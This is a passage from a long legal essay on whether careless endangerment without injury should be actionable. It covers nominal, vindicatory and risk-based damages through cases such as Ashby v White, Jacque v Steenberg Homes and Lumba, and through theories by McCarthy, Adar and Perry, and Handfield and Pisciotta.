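Suppose two plants leaked the same gas over one street and one resident died from it. Under the reasoning in Barker's case, her family could recover from each plant in proportion to the risk it added. A neighbour who breathed just as much gas from both plants but stayed well would recover nothing.

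## Torts that need no loss, and the proposal to add negligence

If an employee of the chemical plant had cut through the neighbours' gardens on his way to repair the valve, the neighbours could have sued the plant for trespass, even if he had done no damage. But the plant owes them nothing for putting their lives at risk.

Trespass to land is actionable per se, so a plaintiff can win without proving any loss. It consists of going onto someone's land, or putting something there, without permission. Lady Hale, then a judge of the UK Supreme Court, recalled a case in which a man laid a row of ridge tiles on his neighbour's roof. The tiles did no harm, and many people might have thought they improved the roof, but the neighbour didn't want them and won.

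Battery, false imprisonment and assault are also actionable per se. Battery is intentionally touching someone without consent or some other legal justification. A man who kisses a sleeping stranger commits battery even if she never finds out. False imprisonment is confining someone without lawful authority. Locking someone in a room is enough, and in English law the prisoner need not know the door is locked. American law usually requires that the prisoner either know of the confinement or be injured by it. Assault requires only that the victim see the blow coming, as with the punch that misses.

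These four torts descend from the writ of trespass, an old form of lawsuit for direct interference with a person or property. Negligence comes from a different form, the action on the case. Adar and Perry propose adding negligence to the group, so that anyone unreasonably endangered by careless conduct could sue immediately. They argue in part that courts already award compensation to people who have lost no money.

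### Four cases and what the courts awarded

Matthew Ashby tried to vote in a parliamentary election in Aylesbury, and the constable William White turned him away. Ashby lost no money, but a jury awarded him £5 for the violation of his right to vote. In *Ashby v White* (1703), three of the four judges on the Court of Queen's Bench overturned the award. Chief Justice John Holt dissented, and the House of Lords then sided with him. Holt thought it pointless to speak of a right without a remedy. He argued that every violation of a right is a kind of damage, even if it costs the victim no money. He pointed out that a man can sue someone who cuffs him on the ear, even if he spends nothing on treatment, or who rides across his land without harming it.

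In *Jacque v Steenberg Homes* (1997), the defendant company had to deliver a mobile home in the Wisconsin winter. The easiest route crossed a field belonging to Harvey and Lois Jacque, a retired couple. They refused permission several times and said money was not the issue. The company ploughed a path through the snow and hauled the home across anyway. The jury found that this had violated the couple's right to keep people off their land but had caused them no loss. It awarded them $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge struck out the $100,000 because the jury had awarded no compensation alongside it, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court restored it. The judges reasoned that a right to exclude people means little if a company can ignore it for a dollar and a $30 fine.

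Walumba Lumba, from the Democratic Republic of Congo, and Kadian Mighty, from Jamaica, had served prison sentences in Britain, and the government wanted to deport them. Its published policy presumed that people in their position should be free while they waited, but from April 2006 to September 2008 officials followed a secret policy of releasing almost nobody. In *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011), six of the nine UK Supreme Court judges held that applying the secret policy had violated both men's right not to be unlawfully detained. Officials would have detained them under the published policy too, because of their criminal records, so a majority concluded that they had lost nothing and awarded each man £1.

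The fourth case, *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), concerned free speech. Chike Uzuegbunam, a student at a public college in Georgia, had the required permit to talk about his religion in one of the campus's two speech zones, but a campus police officer stopped him because people had complained. He sued, and the college dropped its speech rules, so he no longer needed an injunction. He had not asked for compensation, so only his claim for nominal damages remained. The U.S. Supreme Court held, eight to one, that the case could continue on that claim alone. It did not set an amount and sent the case back to the lower courts. Although his claim was constitutional rather than an ordinary tort claim, the majority relied on the common law's long practice of awarding nominal damages to people whose rights had been violated.

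### What nominal damages are for

A court awards nominal damages by default when a plaintiff proves a violation but no loss. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority in Uzuegbunam's case, thought that without this rule the law would oddly protect small financial rights better than important rights that are hard to price, such as the right to speak.

The award can also protect the plaintiff later. If people cross your land for long enough without challenge, the law may give them a right to keep crossing it. Adar and Perry point out that a judgment for a dollar prevents this. It also gives the plaintiff an official acknowledgement that the defendant wronged her. The remedies scholar Caprice Roberts (2021), in *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski*, adds that a nominal award may support a claim for lawyers' fees.

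In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski*, Chief Justice John Roberts, the only dissenter, feared that federal judges would now have to rule on the legality of government policies "whenever a plaintiff asks for a dollar" (quoted in Courthouse News). According to Vile (2021), he also suggested that a defendant could end such a case by paying the dollar. That suggestion makes sense only if the plaintiff wants the dollar, rather than a court ruling that the college violated his rights.

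On a lucky street, where the danger has passed and nobody fell ill, a nominal award would not protect the neighbours from future harm, though they could still want the acknowledgement. The Supreme Court said that a plaintiff who asks for nominal damages also needs a legal claim that courts recognise. Uzuegbunam had one because the Constitution protects speech. The neighbours would first have to show that they have a right not to be carelessly endangered, and having a remedy for violated rights does not establish that this right exists.

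### Whether the violation itself is worth more than £1

Mighty spent about two years in detention, and £1 looks like insulting compensation for that. Some theorists think the mistake is to ask only what he lost.

Robert Stevens, whom Canada's Supreme Court cited when it denied that people have a right against mere risk, argued in *Torts and Rights* (2007) that damages serve two purposes. One part of an award substitutes for the right itself, which a court should value as it stood when the defendant violated it. The other part compensates for any further losses. An example the English judge Lord Halsbury gave in 1900 shows the appeal of this view. If someone takes a chair from your room and keeps it for a year, he can hardly ask to pay less because you seldom sat in it and had plenty of other chairs.

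*Vindicatory Damages*, a 2015 Federal Court of Australia speech by the judge James Edelman, quotes the legal scholar Eric Descheemaeker on the two models behind this dispute. Under the older model, the court compensates the consequences of a violation, while under the newer one it compensates the violation itself as the injury.

Lord Dyson, who wrote the leading judgment in Lumba's case, kept to the older model. The two men's lawyers had relied on an earlier case in which police failed to review a man's detention on time and so held him unlawfully for two hours and twenty minutes. He received £500, although a review would have kept him in custody. The court reasoned that the wrong was the detention itself, so without it he would have been free. Lord Dyson disagreed, because the man would otherwise have been held lawfully in the same cell. He also rejected an extra sum to mark the importance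 of the right. He saw no clear reason why such awards would be limited to false imprisonment or to wrongs by the state, and he declined to let "such an unruly horse loose on our law". He thought compensation or nominal damages, a formal declaration and, in bad enough cases, punitive damages were sufficient.

Three of his colleagues disagreed about the money. Lord Walker would have given each man £1,000, and Lord Hope accepted that figure, though he would have chosen a lower one. Lady Hale suggested £500. She thought a court should be able to mark a violation without pretending to compensate a loss or punish anyone, and she found a precedent in negligence. In 2003 the House of Lords had refused to award a mother the cost of raising a healthy child born after a careless sterilisation, but gave her a fixed £15,000 to recognise the wrong.

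Mr Justice Hogan of the Irish Supreme Court shares the dissenters' unease. According to the commentary *Damages and the essence of false imprisonment*, he said in 2022 that nominal awards would "seriously devalue the tort of false imprisonment", which he thought normally entitles the victim to a substantial sum. The English judges have kept Lumba's rule but not extended it. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2019), they refused to limit a later group of wrongly detained people to nominal damages. The difference seems to be that the government could have detained Lumba lawfully but had no lawful way to detain the later group.

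The Oxford law professor Sandy Steel observes that arguments about whether an award is based on loss can't get far until we say what a loss is. Much of the disagreement over Lumba is about what counts as a loss. Lumba lost a great deal compared with being free, but nothing compared with being detained under a properly published policy. Lord Dyson used the second comparison, which is the usual one for compensation. But it isn't obvious that a government should be able to use it, since it lets officials who broke the law rely on what they would have done if they had obeyed it.

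The neighbours could use Stevens's theory only if they had the right in question, and he is unlikely to agree that they do. In *The Golden Victory*, a message to an online discussion group for lawyers, Stevens (2007) said that some rights are actionable only on proof of loss, and that compensation for the loss is then the only remedy. The sterilisation case doesn't help the neighbours much either, because the mother had gone through a pregnancy that she had asked the doctors to prevent. A 1999 Israeli decision supports them better, because it treated a patient's loss of an informed choice through doctors' carelessness as harm in itself, even if nothing else went wrong. But Adar and Perry report that a 2018 decision reduced this to a kind of emotional harm, which a person who never learns of the carelessness does not suffer.

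### Whether the law of negligence contradicts itself

Adar and Perry's first argument for changing the law is that the four elements of negligence are inconsistent. They ask what could make the eventual injury wrongful if the breach of duty was not already a wrong. Causation alone can't, because a driver who hits someone through no fault of his own has committed no tort. They conclude that the breach must have been a wrong from the start.

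But two things can be wrong together when neither is wrong alone. Drinking is lawful and so is driving, yet the law can ban drunk driving without contradiction. Carelessness and injury could likewise combine into one legal wrong, as they do in Gardner's account of negligence.

Adar and Perry think their argument also works if the duty of care is owed to the public, as Judge Andrews suggested in Palsgraf, since a public wrong is still a wrong. That may be so, but the public should then be the one to respond. If the plant breached a duty to everyone, an inspector could fine it, and we would still have no reason to let a particular neighbour collect.

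They see two ways to make the law consistent. One is to abolish the duty of care and keep the harm requirement. Judges would then lose a useful tool for limiting liability, and people would be free to act carelessly as long as they paid for any injuries. They prefer the other way, which is to keep the duty and abolish the harm requirement. Goldberg and Zipursky's reading of the duty would let a court keep both the duty and the harm requirement without inconsistency.

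Adar and Perry also argue that the change would bring negligence into line with the rest of the law. You can sue for a broken contract without proving a loss. Crimes such as attempted murder need no injury. A trustee who abuses his position is liable even if the beneficiary is no worse off. Adar and Perry list about nine torts that need no proof of material harm, and describe those that do, such as deceit, as the exception.

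The list includes slander, but Stevens points out that most slanders are actionable only if they cause a loss. The exceptions include false accusations of a crime punishable by prison and of incompetence at one's job. English and American law have thus long required a loss for some slanders but not others, which suggests that the harm requirement in negligence is less unusual than Adar and Perry make it seem.

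The comparison with contract supports the proposal better. Suppose you pay a solicitor to check the title to a house, and she doesn't bother, but the title turns out to be good. She promised to take reasonable care and didn't, so you can sue her for breach of contract and collect nominal damages. If you had no contract with her and had to sue in negligence, you would get nothing. The same carelessness is a completed wrong in contract but not in negligence, so courts already understand a duty of care that someone can breach without causing loss. Unlike the solicitor, though, the plant never promised its neighbours anything.

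### Three features of careless conduct

The second argument is about fairness between the careless person and the person in danger. Adar and Perry say that careless conduct has three features that make it a wrong to that person, whatever happens next:

1. It breaches a duty owed to her.
2. It fails to respect her as someone entitled to equal freedom and safety.
3. It seriously threatens what she values most, such as her life and health.

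They think that any one of the three features is enough to support a claim. But the first assumes that the duty is a duty not to endanger, which defenders of the harm requirement deny. The second, on its own, would support too many claims. Someone who pushes to the front of a queue also takes more than an equal share of freedom, and hardly anyone would let the people behind him sue.

The third feature explains why the queue is different, since the queue-jumper threatens nobody's life. Adar and Perry support it by listing what risks do to people even if no injury follows. A risk may be one too many when added to the others a person faces. It may frighten people, make them pay for precautions, lower the value of their homes or raise their insurance premiums. It may also take away choices, as when passengers who refuse to wear masks during a pandemic make flying too dangerous for someone else.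 Almost none of this happened on the lucky street, where nobody knew about the gas. Adar and Perry answer that unaware victims are still wronged, because of the first two features.

The features are more convincing together than alone. The plant's managers endangered their neighbours' lives, without any good reason, to save the plant $20,000. The neighbours, and not just the public, seem to have something to complain about. Adar and Perry guess that most people would agree, though they say they cannot test this. They also note that the legal terms "negligence" and "breach" sound like criticism of what the defendant did before anyone got hurt. This is some evidence about how people think of careless conduct, but weaker evidence about lawsuits, because we can be outraged at a drunk driver who gets home safely and still be satisfied when a court takes away his licence.

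Hurd objects that risks are only estimates. Adar and Perry reply that an unreasonable risk is an objective threat, which the plaintiff must prove. This reply creates a problem for their own view, because if only carriers of a rare gene were in danger, the plant could defeat everyone else's claims with a blood test. They would do better to adopt Handfield and Pisciotta's standard, which depends on the evidence available to the managers.

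### The proposed remedies and mass claims

Adar and Perry agree that people who have lost nothing should get no compensation. Their proposal would allow other remedies, including injunctions and payments based on the size of the risk. Three existing kinds of award would be available after the danger has passed.

*Nominal damages* would go to anyone who proves the breach. If each neighbour on the street received $1, the plant would pay $100. Across all 1,000 streets in the example, the plants would pay 100,000 people $100,000 in total, after saving $20 million on maintenance. Awards this small would acknowledge the wrong but do little to deter it.

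*Punitive damages* would require outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's safety. A manager who knew the valve was failing and took the chance might meet that standard, but one who forgot to book the repair would not. Adar and Perry cite the Jacques' case to show that courts can award punitive damages on top of a nominal sum. Some courts won't do this. The Texas Supreme Court held in 1934 that punitive damages require actual loss and that a nominal award is not enough.

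*Disgorgement damages* would make the plant hand over what it gained by its carelessness. Adar and Perry think this is fair at least when a defendant knowingly skipped a precaution to save money. The gain here is $20,000, or $200 for each of the 100 neighbours. If every neighbour could claim the whole gain, the plant would pay $2 million. If only the first to sue could claim it, the other 99 would get nothing, which was also a worry in the Canadian lottery case.

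The main practical difficulty with the proposal is still the number of possible plaintiffs. As with medical monitoring, payments to healthy people might leave less for the sick. Judges would also know less about how dangerous the conduct was, because an actual injury is good evidence of that.

In Ashby's case, Holt dismissed worries about the number of lawsuits, saying, "If men will multiply injuries, actions must be multiplied too." Adar and Perry take the concern more seriously, but they expect few claims, because most people never find out that someone endangered them, and most who do won't think it worth suing. When many people do want to sue, courts could combine their claims, give everyone the same nominal sum, demand stronger proof, or award punitive damages to only one plaintiff.

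These limits would keep the numbers down, but some of them fit badly with the argument about fairness. If the plant wronged each of the 100 neighbours, it is odd to give one of them a large sum and treat the matter as closed for the other 99. A single award makes good sense as a way to deter the plant, but it then becomes something like a reward for bringing the case. Adar and Perry acknowledge that fairness and efficiency will sometimes conflict, and they leave open what a court should do when that happens.

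Adar and Perry also suggest that each person should have only one claim, either for the risk or for the injury. Someone who sued over the leak could not sue again if she fell ill. This rule prevents double payment and duplicate trials, but they admit that it may seem harsh. It would be absurd for nominal damages, because a neighbour who sued over the risk would give up a possible $5 million claim for a dollar. She would be wise to wait until she was sure that she was healthy. A court could easily make an exception for token sums, because a dollar would duplicate almost none of a later award.

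### How much the older torts resemble endangerment

Treating careless endangerment like trespass and battery faces an obvious objection. The employee who walks through the garden uses the neighbours' land, and the man on the train touches a stranger's face, but a driver who runs a red light and misses a pedestrian has neither touched her nor used anything of hers.

The gas did reach the neighbours' gardens and lungs, but nobody at the plant meant it to, and the law treats unintended contact differently. In American law, if you carelessly let your car skid onto someone's lawn, you are liable only if it does harm there. English law reached a similar position for injuries to the person in *Letang v Cooper* (1965). A woman was sunbathing on the grass at a hotel where people parked, and a driver who hadn't noticed her ran over her legs. She had missed the deadline for a negligence claim, so she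 sued for trespass to the person. The Court of Appeal held that if the driver didn't mean to hit her, negligence was her only claim, and that negligence requires damage.

A special rule applies to invisible pollution, even when a company knows where it will land. In *Bradley v American Smelting and Refining* (1985), a couple in Washington State sued over microscopic metal particles from a copper smelter that had settled on their property. The state's highest court allowed claims for trespass by particles, but only for people who could prove actual and substantial damage. Otherwise, the judges said, every landowner within a hundred miles of a factory could sue.

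In outline, the American rules compare with the proposed tort like this:

| | Must the defendant touch, enter or confine? | Must the victim know? | Must the defendant intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trespass to land | Yes | No | Yes |
| Battery | Yes | No | Yes |
| False imprisonment | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Assault | No | Yes | Yes |
| Careless endangerment (proposed) | No | No | No |

Assault is in one way the closest match, since the blow may never land, but the neighbours didn't see the gas coming.

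Defenders of the comparison can reply, first, that intention in these torts has little to do with fault. The stranger who thinks your field is his own still commits trespass by walking on it, because he meant to walk there. The plant's managers behaved much worse than he did. If the law gives you a dollar against a man who made an innocent mistake, it seems perverse to refuse one against managers who risked your life.

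They can also point out that these torts share no single requirement. Assault is actionable per se without any contact. In English law, false imprisonment requires neither contact nor the victim's knowledge. If someone locks you in your bedroom while you sleep, you are wronged because you could not have left if you had tried. A right not to be carelessly endangered would likewise protect people against something that could have happened but didn't.

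The false imprisonment comparison is the better of the two, but false imprisonment still differs from imposing a risk. The person who locked the door controlled where you could go until it was unlocked, whereas the neighbours could go wherever they liked while the gas was in the air. A critic who follows Ripstein will say that each of the older torts involves taking over a decision that belongs to the victim, such as who comes onto her land, who touches her or where she goes. Ripstein already disagrees with Adar and Perry about whether imposing a risk on people takes over a decision of theirs.

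The defenders could make more of another comparison, with the law of trusts. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him hand it over, with the profits, although the child could never have had it. The court did not find that he had cheated anyone or caused a loss. It held him liable because trustees who could keep such leases would have a reason not to try very hard to renew them for the beneficiary. Unlike a trustee, the plant never agreed to look after its neighbours' interests, but the case still shows that private law can act against a danger to one person's interests by giving that person a claim.

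These comparisons show that a private lawsuit without a loss is coherent. They give less support to the claim that endangerment should also be a tort, because each of the older torts protects a right that people already accept on other grounds.

Ronen Avraham, a critic of tort law in general, reviewed the proposal at Jotwell in November 2022. He welcomes the article and says that nobody had defended the idea so vigorously for a very long time. He asks when the time limit for suing should start and, more broadly, whether tort law is worth keeping at all, given how badly it works. Adar and Perry think it morally objectionable to say that people are free to breach their duties as long as they pay for any harm. Avraham replies that scholars who judge the law by its efficiency accept that view, so the argument will not persuade them. Those scholars want to know whether making the plant pay for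 the risk would lead it to fix the valve, rather than whether it wronged its neighbours.

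## Proposals to make people pay for the risks they impose

Some lawyers and philosophers propose that careless people pay for the risks they impose, whether or not anyone is hurt. The payment, called risk-based damages, equals the probability of an injury multiplied by its size. After a leak at a plant, for example, each neighbour would get $5,000 instead of the dollar she would get in nominal damages. If the plant's owner knew that a leak would cost $500,000 even if no one fell ill, it would be foolish to skip $20,000 worth of maintenance.

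The philosopher David McCarthy offers a moral argument for such payments. In *Liability and risk* (1996), he set aside the usual conditions of liability (harm, causation and fault) and made imposing a risk central to when one person is liable to another, and for how much. In 1997 he tied this view to a theory of rights.

### A right not to have risks imposed on you

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) defends the Risk Thesis, the claim that everyone has a right that other people not impose risks of harm on them. He also defends the Compensation Idea, the claim that, other things being equal, a person who infringes someone's right owes that person compensation.

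The Risk Thesis seems to forbid driving and cooking, which always carry some risk to other people. McCarthy replies that infringing a right is sometimes permissible. Suppose a man suddenly needs a drug to save his life, and a neighbour who owns plenty of it is away. He may take a little, but he must compensate her afterwards, which he would not have to do if the drug had not been hers. Following the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, McCarthy concludes that people may infringe a right if doing so brings enough good relative to the burden on the right's holder.

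He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. A driver who exposes a passer-by to a one-in-ten-million chance of death infringes her right, but the burden is so slight that the pleasure of the drive justifies it. The plant had no justification, because it imposed an expected loss of $500,000 to save $20,000.

McCarthy thinks it would be a mistake to say that people have a right only against high risks, even though saying so would avoid the odd-sounding claim that every passing car infringes the rights of everyone on the pavement. He imagines that Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. Dumping it in a pond would expose one neighbour to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, while pouring it into a river would expose a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each. Using the river is much worse, since one person can be expected to die. Yet if "high" began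 at 1 in 100,000, only dumping the chemical in the pond would infringe anyone's right. This is a good argument against a cut-off, though someone could condemn using the river because of the expected death, without supposing that a million people each have a complaint of their own.

The Compensation Idea is also open to dispute. *Explaining Compensatory Duties* (2010) argues that duties to compensate come from a single duty either not to harm people or to compensate them for the harm, rather than from infringed rights. A plant on a lucky street has kept this duty because it has harmed nobody.

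### Four ways to pay

McCarthy suggests three ways the plant could pay its neighbours if it does owe them compensation for the risk, and Handfield and Pisciotta add a fourth.

Under the *direct payment rule*, the plant immediately pays each neighbour the expected loss, for a total of 100 × $5,000 = $500,000, whether or not any harm follows.

Under the *natural lottery rule*, it pays $5 million for each death and nothing if no one dies. The expected number of deaths on the street is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so the expected bill is 0.1 × $5 million, which is again $500,000.

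The *risk proportionality rule* applies to injuries that might have had more than one cause. Each person who contributed to the risk pays a share of the victim's loss equal to his share of the total risk. In Handfield and Pisciotta's example, a careless defendant exposes people to a toxic substance that raises their chance of cancer from 10% to 15%. Of every 1,000 people exposed, about 150 will get cancer. About 100 of them would have got it anyway, and nobody can tell which. The defendant therefore pays a third of each victim's loss. If each loss is $5 million, he pays about $250 million in total (150 × $1.67 million), which equals the loss from the 50 extra cancers.

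Under the usual standard of proof, the same defendant would pay nothing, because each victim's cancer probably had another cause. Gerecke notes in *Risk Exposure as Injury* (1990) that a plaintiff who relies on statistics has to show that the exposure more than doubled the rate of the disease. Gerecke would treat the exposure itself as the injury and let a plaintiff with a 30% chance of being the defendant's victim recover 30% of her damages. The usual standard can also make defendants pay too much. In an example from Fischer's *Proportional Liability* (1993), a company probably caused 60 of 100 cancers but has to pay for all 100, because each victim can show a 60% chance that the company caused hers.

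Handfield and Pisciotta propose a *hybrid rule*, under which careless people pay according to the risk they impose, but the money goes only to people who get hurt. In their example, each of ten drivers exposes each of the others to a 5% risk of an injury that would take $200 to compensate. Each driver owes $10 for each of the other nine, so the pool can draw on $900. The expected number of injuries is 10 × 9 × 0.05 = 4.5, which would also cost $900 to compensate. If six injuries occur, the pool is $300 short, so a real scheme would need reserves or many more drivers.

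For the plants, which are each the only source of gas on their street, the rules compare like this:

| | Plant on a lucky street pays | Plant on a street with one death pays | Each healthy neighbour gets | Family of a neighbour who dies gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | $500,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Natural lottery | $0 | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Risk proportionality | $0 | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
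| Hybrid | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $5 million |

Handfield and Pisciotta do not think one rule has to cover everything. A legislature could choose one for car accidents and let courts choose another for toxic substances.

### Why a guarantee counts as compensation

Under the natural lottery rule, as under the harm requirement, people who escape injury get no money. McCarthy nevertheless thinks that the rule compensates them in full. When the gas escaped, each neighbour acquired a guarantee that the plant would pay for any illness the gas caused. Because the plant would make up her whole loss if she fell ill, she ends up no worse off than she would have been without the leak, whether or not she stays well. The risk and the guarantee together therefore leave her prospects unchanged.

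In McCarthy's view, negligence law already compensates people who are put at risk but not harmed, because it gives them a claim to damages if harm occurs. That claim is worth something even if they never need it, just as fire insurance is worth something to a householder whose home doesn't burn down.

The argument assumes that the plant will certainly keep its guarantee, as McCarthy acknowledges. If the plant has only an even chance of paying, because it may be bankrupt by then or the family may be unable to prove the cause, the guarantee is worth $2,500 to each neighbour instead of $5,000.

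It also assumes that money can make up for the injury. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss an example of McCarthy's in which scientists at a hospital accidentally expose a visitor, Jones, to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. No sum could compensate her for dying young. But she might have accepted such a small risk beforehand for some amount of money, so they suggest paying her that amount at once. The plant's neighbours were also at risk of death, and the same reasoning favours paying them directly.

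Under the direct payment rule, the neighbours on a lucky street still have a claim decades later. The plant has owed each of them $5,000 since the day of the leak, and their good health doesn't cancel the debt, just as a borrower must repay a loan even if the lender never needed the money. Other supporters of risk-based damages would not go so far. According to Vincent's *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk* (2005), the American law professor Glen Robinson wanted courts to award such damages only while the danger lasts. Under his proposal, the neighbours could have sued in the first few years, but not once everyone knew they had escaped harm.

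### Pooling the money and the claims

Christopher Schroeder had already argued, in *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks* (1990), that corrective justice supports liability for risk. In a passage that Handfield and Pisciotta quote, he says it is unfair to judge people by "criteria, information or theories" they could not have had when they decided what to do. Nobody at any of the 1,000 plants could have known which streets would escape harm. If we judge the managers on what they could have known, they all did the same thing, and it seems natural to charge them all the same amount. Schroeder favoured pooling the risks, and Handfield and Pisciotta say that a scheme based on their hybrid rule would resemble his.

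Calling a pool corrective justice is contentious. The legal theorist Richard Wright holds that corrective justice rules pools out, because each wrongdoer's duty has to match the right of the person he wronged. If a pool takes $500,000 from a lucky plant for bereaved families on other streets, the justification isn't anything the plant did to those families.

Simons, who published a comment on Schroeder's article, also thinks corrective justice can allow payment for risk. Under real liability for risk, according to Simons, a defendant could not escape liability by proving that no harm occurred, and a victim could not collect in full by proving that she was harmed. Only direct payment meets both conditions. The hybrid rule meets the first, since it charges careless people for the risk, but not the second, since it pays victims for the harm. The natural lottery rule meets neither, which makes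 it hard to see as more than ordinary negligence law with a new explanation.

David Rosenberg, a Harvard law professor who has worked on many mass-injury cases as counsel and expert witness, puts less weight on justice between the parties. In *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases* (1996), he argues that deterrence is the strongest reason for risk-based claims, and perhaps the only good one. He thinks such claims deter better if courts hear them together. Suppose it costs $50,000 to prove how dangerous the gas was. No neighbour would spend that to recover $5,000, but all 100 could share the cost and keep $450,000 between them.

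Critics of such group cases object that people lose control of their own claims and never get their day in court. Rosenberg asks what people would choose before they knew how they would fare. He points out that people often give up their day in court for a settlement, and he thinks they would also rationally trade it for lower prices, higher wages or better protection from accidents. He concludes that they would choose a system that required everyone to join the group.

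That is a plausible account of what the neighbours would want before the leak. But if deterrence is the only reason to make the plant pay, it doesn't much matter who gets the money, and a $500,000 fine would work as well. Rosenberg's argument therefore supports charging the plant, but not McCarthy's claim that the neighbours have a right to compensation.

### Ripstein's objection

In his 1999 book, Ripstein argued that basing liability on risk removes the effects of chance but gives up too much. According to Handfield and Pisciotta, he objected that such a theory can no longer explain why liability should depend on carelessness, or why damages should match the plaintiff's loss. If the wrong is imposing a risk, careful drivers commit it too. And if the payment is for the risk, it should depend on the probability of a broken leg, not on how much the broken leg actually costs.

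Handfield and Pisciotta explain well why a court would base damages on the plaintiff's actual injury, such as a broken leg, even if liability is ultimately about risk. If a guarantee of full payment compensates for the risk, then honoring it means paying whatever the injury costs.

Handfield and Pisciotta's answer about carelessness is weaker. They suggest defining "imposing a risk" to mean breaching a duty of care. If everybody is careful, nobody counts as imposing a risk. If only the driver is careless, the driver imposes all of the extra risk, and if the pedestrian is careless too, they share it. Handfield and Pisciotta admit that this is something of a legal fiction, because careful driving is also dangerous. They leave open whether any principled idea of risk would draw the line between careful and careless behaviour in the same place as the law.

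The definition also fits badly with McCarthy's own argument. The man who took his neighbour's drug did nothing wrong and still owed her compensation. If people owe compensation for permissible infringements, a careful driver who kills a child owes it to the child's family, though negligence law doesn't require him to pay. McCarthy can accept this, since he doesn't treat fault as a condition of liability. Handfield and Pisciotta want a theory that fits negligence law, so they need a reason to exempt the careful driver that doesn't also exempt the man who took the drug.

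Ripstein also objected that liability for risk would have a different basis from all other liability in private law. Handfield and Pisciotta do not answer this objection. They concede that his account is the better interpretation of existing law, and claim only that theirs may be a better guide to reforming it.

The two sides also disagree about patients who lose a chance of recovery. Ripstein thinks that courts which compensate these patients do so for a lost chance, not for a risk. Handfield and Pisciotta see no difference between the two. If someone burns your lottery ticket, you lose a chance of winning the jackpot, and you could equally say that he exposed you to a risk of not winning it.

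Vincent does see a difference. If a room has four doors, one leading to safety and the others to hungry lions, someone who locks the safe door leaves you no way to reach safety, while someone who unlocks another lion's door only makes a bad choice more likely. This contrast works only when the patient loses every chance. Malcolm Gregg's doctor reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%, which is more like unlocking another lion's door.

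Robinson relied on lost chances to show that courts already compensate for losses that have not happened. He added that damages for a serious injury often include money for future care, which the plaintiff may not live to need. Vincent answers that future care is a cost of an injury that already exists. That seems right, and the healthy neighbours have no such injury.

### Paying twice

Suppose the plant pays a neighbour $5,000 for the risk, and a year later she dies of the gas. If her family can also collect $5 million, the plant's expected bill for the street is $1 million, twice the expected loss. Subtracting the earlier payment from the family's $5 million would lower the expected bill only to $999,500.

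McCarthy avoids the problem by arguing that we have a right that others not impose risks on us, but no separate right that they not harm us. He counts knowingly harming someone as imposing a risk with a probability of one. On this view there is only one right to compensate for, so the plant must follow one rule or the other.

A serious objection to this answer is that it implies the plants that killed someone infringed exactly the same rights as the plants that killed nobody. A widow would probably say that the plant wronged her husband by killing him, not just by exposing him to the same risk as his neighbors. McCarthy accepts the implication because he thinks that whether an act is permissible depends on its expected consequences, not its actual ones.

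Another, more practical answer is that a neighbour who receives $5,000 for the risk could use it to buy insurance. At a fair price, insurance against a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 million loss costs $5,000. Some of the proposals that Fischer surveys would instead make the defendant buy the policy or put the same money into a fund. Anyone who then fell ill would collect from the insurer or the fund, and nobody would be paid twice.

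### Measuring the risk

The direct payment rule requires someone to work out who endangered whom, and by how much. McCarthy agrees that this is usually very hard, and it is one of his main reasons for thinking that the natural lottery rule should govern most risks. A court applying the natural lottery rule only has to find out who was hurt and who caused it, without knowing the probability. The rule also requires far fewer payments. For a 1-in-10,000 risk, direct payment means paying about 10,000 times as often. Under direct payment, the driver in his example would owe the passer-by 50 cents if her death is valued at $5 million, plus something to everyone else on the road.

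Even when risk is measured perfectly, the threat of liability can give each person less reason to take care as the total danger grows, which Fischer calls the probability paradox. He imagines that someone carelessly leaves a land mine in a road, with an 80% chance of killing a motorist, a loss of $1 million. The owner has a reason to spend up to the expected loss of $800,000 on removing it. If nine other people have each left an identical mine in the same road, someone will almost certainly die, after which other drivers will stay away. Each mine then has a 10% chance of being the one that kills, so each owner has a reason to spend only up to $100,000. With 100 mines, the figure falls to $10,000.

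An economist might accept the lower figures. If it costs $150,000 to remove a mine, clearing all ten would cost $1.5 million to prevent a loss of $1 million. But the lower figures are awkward for anyone who thinks that each owner wrongs the motorist, because each owes less as more people commit the same wrong. Fischer notes that ordinary negligence law has the same effect if the owners know about each other's mines and expect a court to be able to identify whose mine exploded. The paradox is therefore a reason to doubt that risk-based damages would deter people better than negligence law, but not a reason to think they would deter people less.

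A more ordinary difficulty is that courts may overestimate a risk while it is in the news, as the sudden-acceleration scare at Toyota illustrates. Regulators received 3,054 reports of the problem in just over ten years, and 43% of them came in February and March 2010, at the height of the news coverage. According to Scheuerman, investigators traced only six to the vehicle and found that the most common cause was drivers pressing the wrong pedal. A court that had set risk-based damages in the spring of 2010 would probably have set them much too high. The danger was partly real, though, because the investigators also found that floor mats could trap the accelerator and that some pedals stuck.

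### Scheuerman's case and the money for the sick

Scheuerman opposes all private lawsuits over mere exposure to risk. She denies that risk is harm and argues that dropping the harm requirement would not serve deterrence, compensation, corrective justice or civil recourse. She does not object to public regulation, which often applies before anyone gets hurt. For example, Toyota repaired more than five million vehicles in the United States through recalls, without any driver having to prove an injury.

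Handfield and Pisciotta can agree with her that risk is not harm, since they claim only that imposing a risk is a wrong. Her view about deterrence is harder to accept as a general rule. In the example of the toxic substance that raises the risk of cancer from 10% to 15%, the defendant causes 50 cancers and pays for none of them. Unless a regulator steps in, the defendant has little financial reason to be careful. Her view is more convincing where a regulator is already watching and a repair costs little, as with the floor mats.

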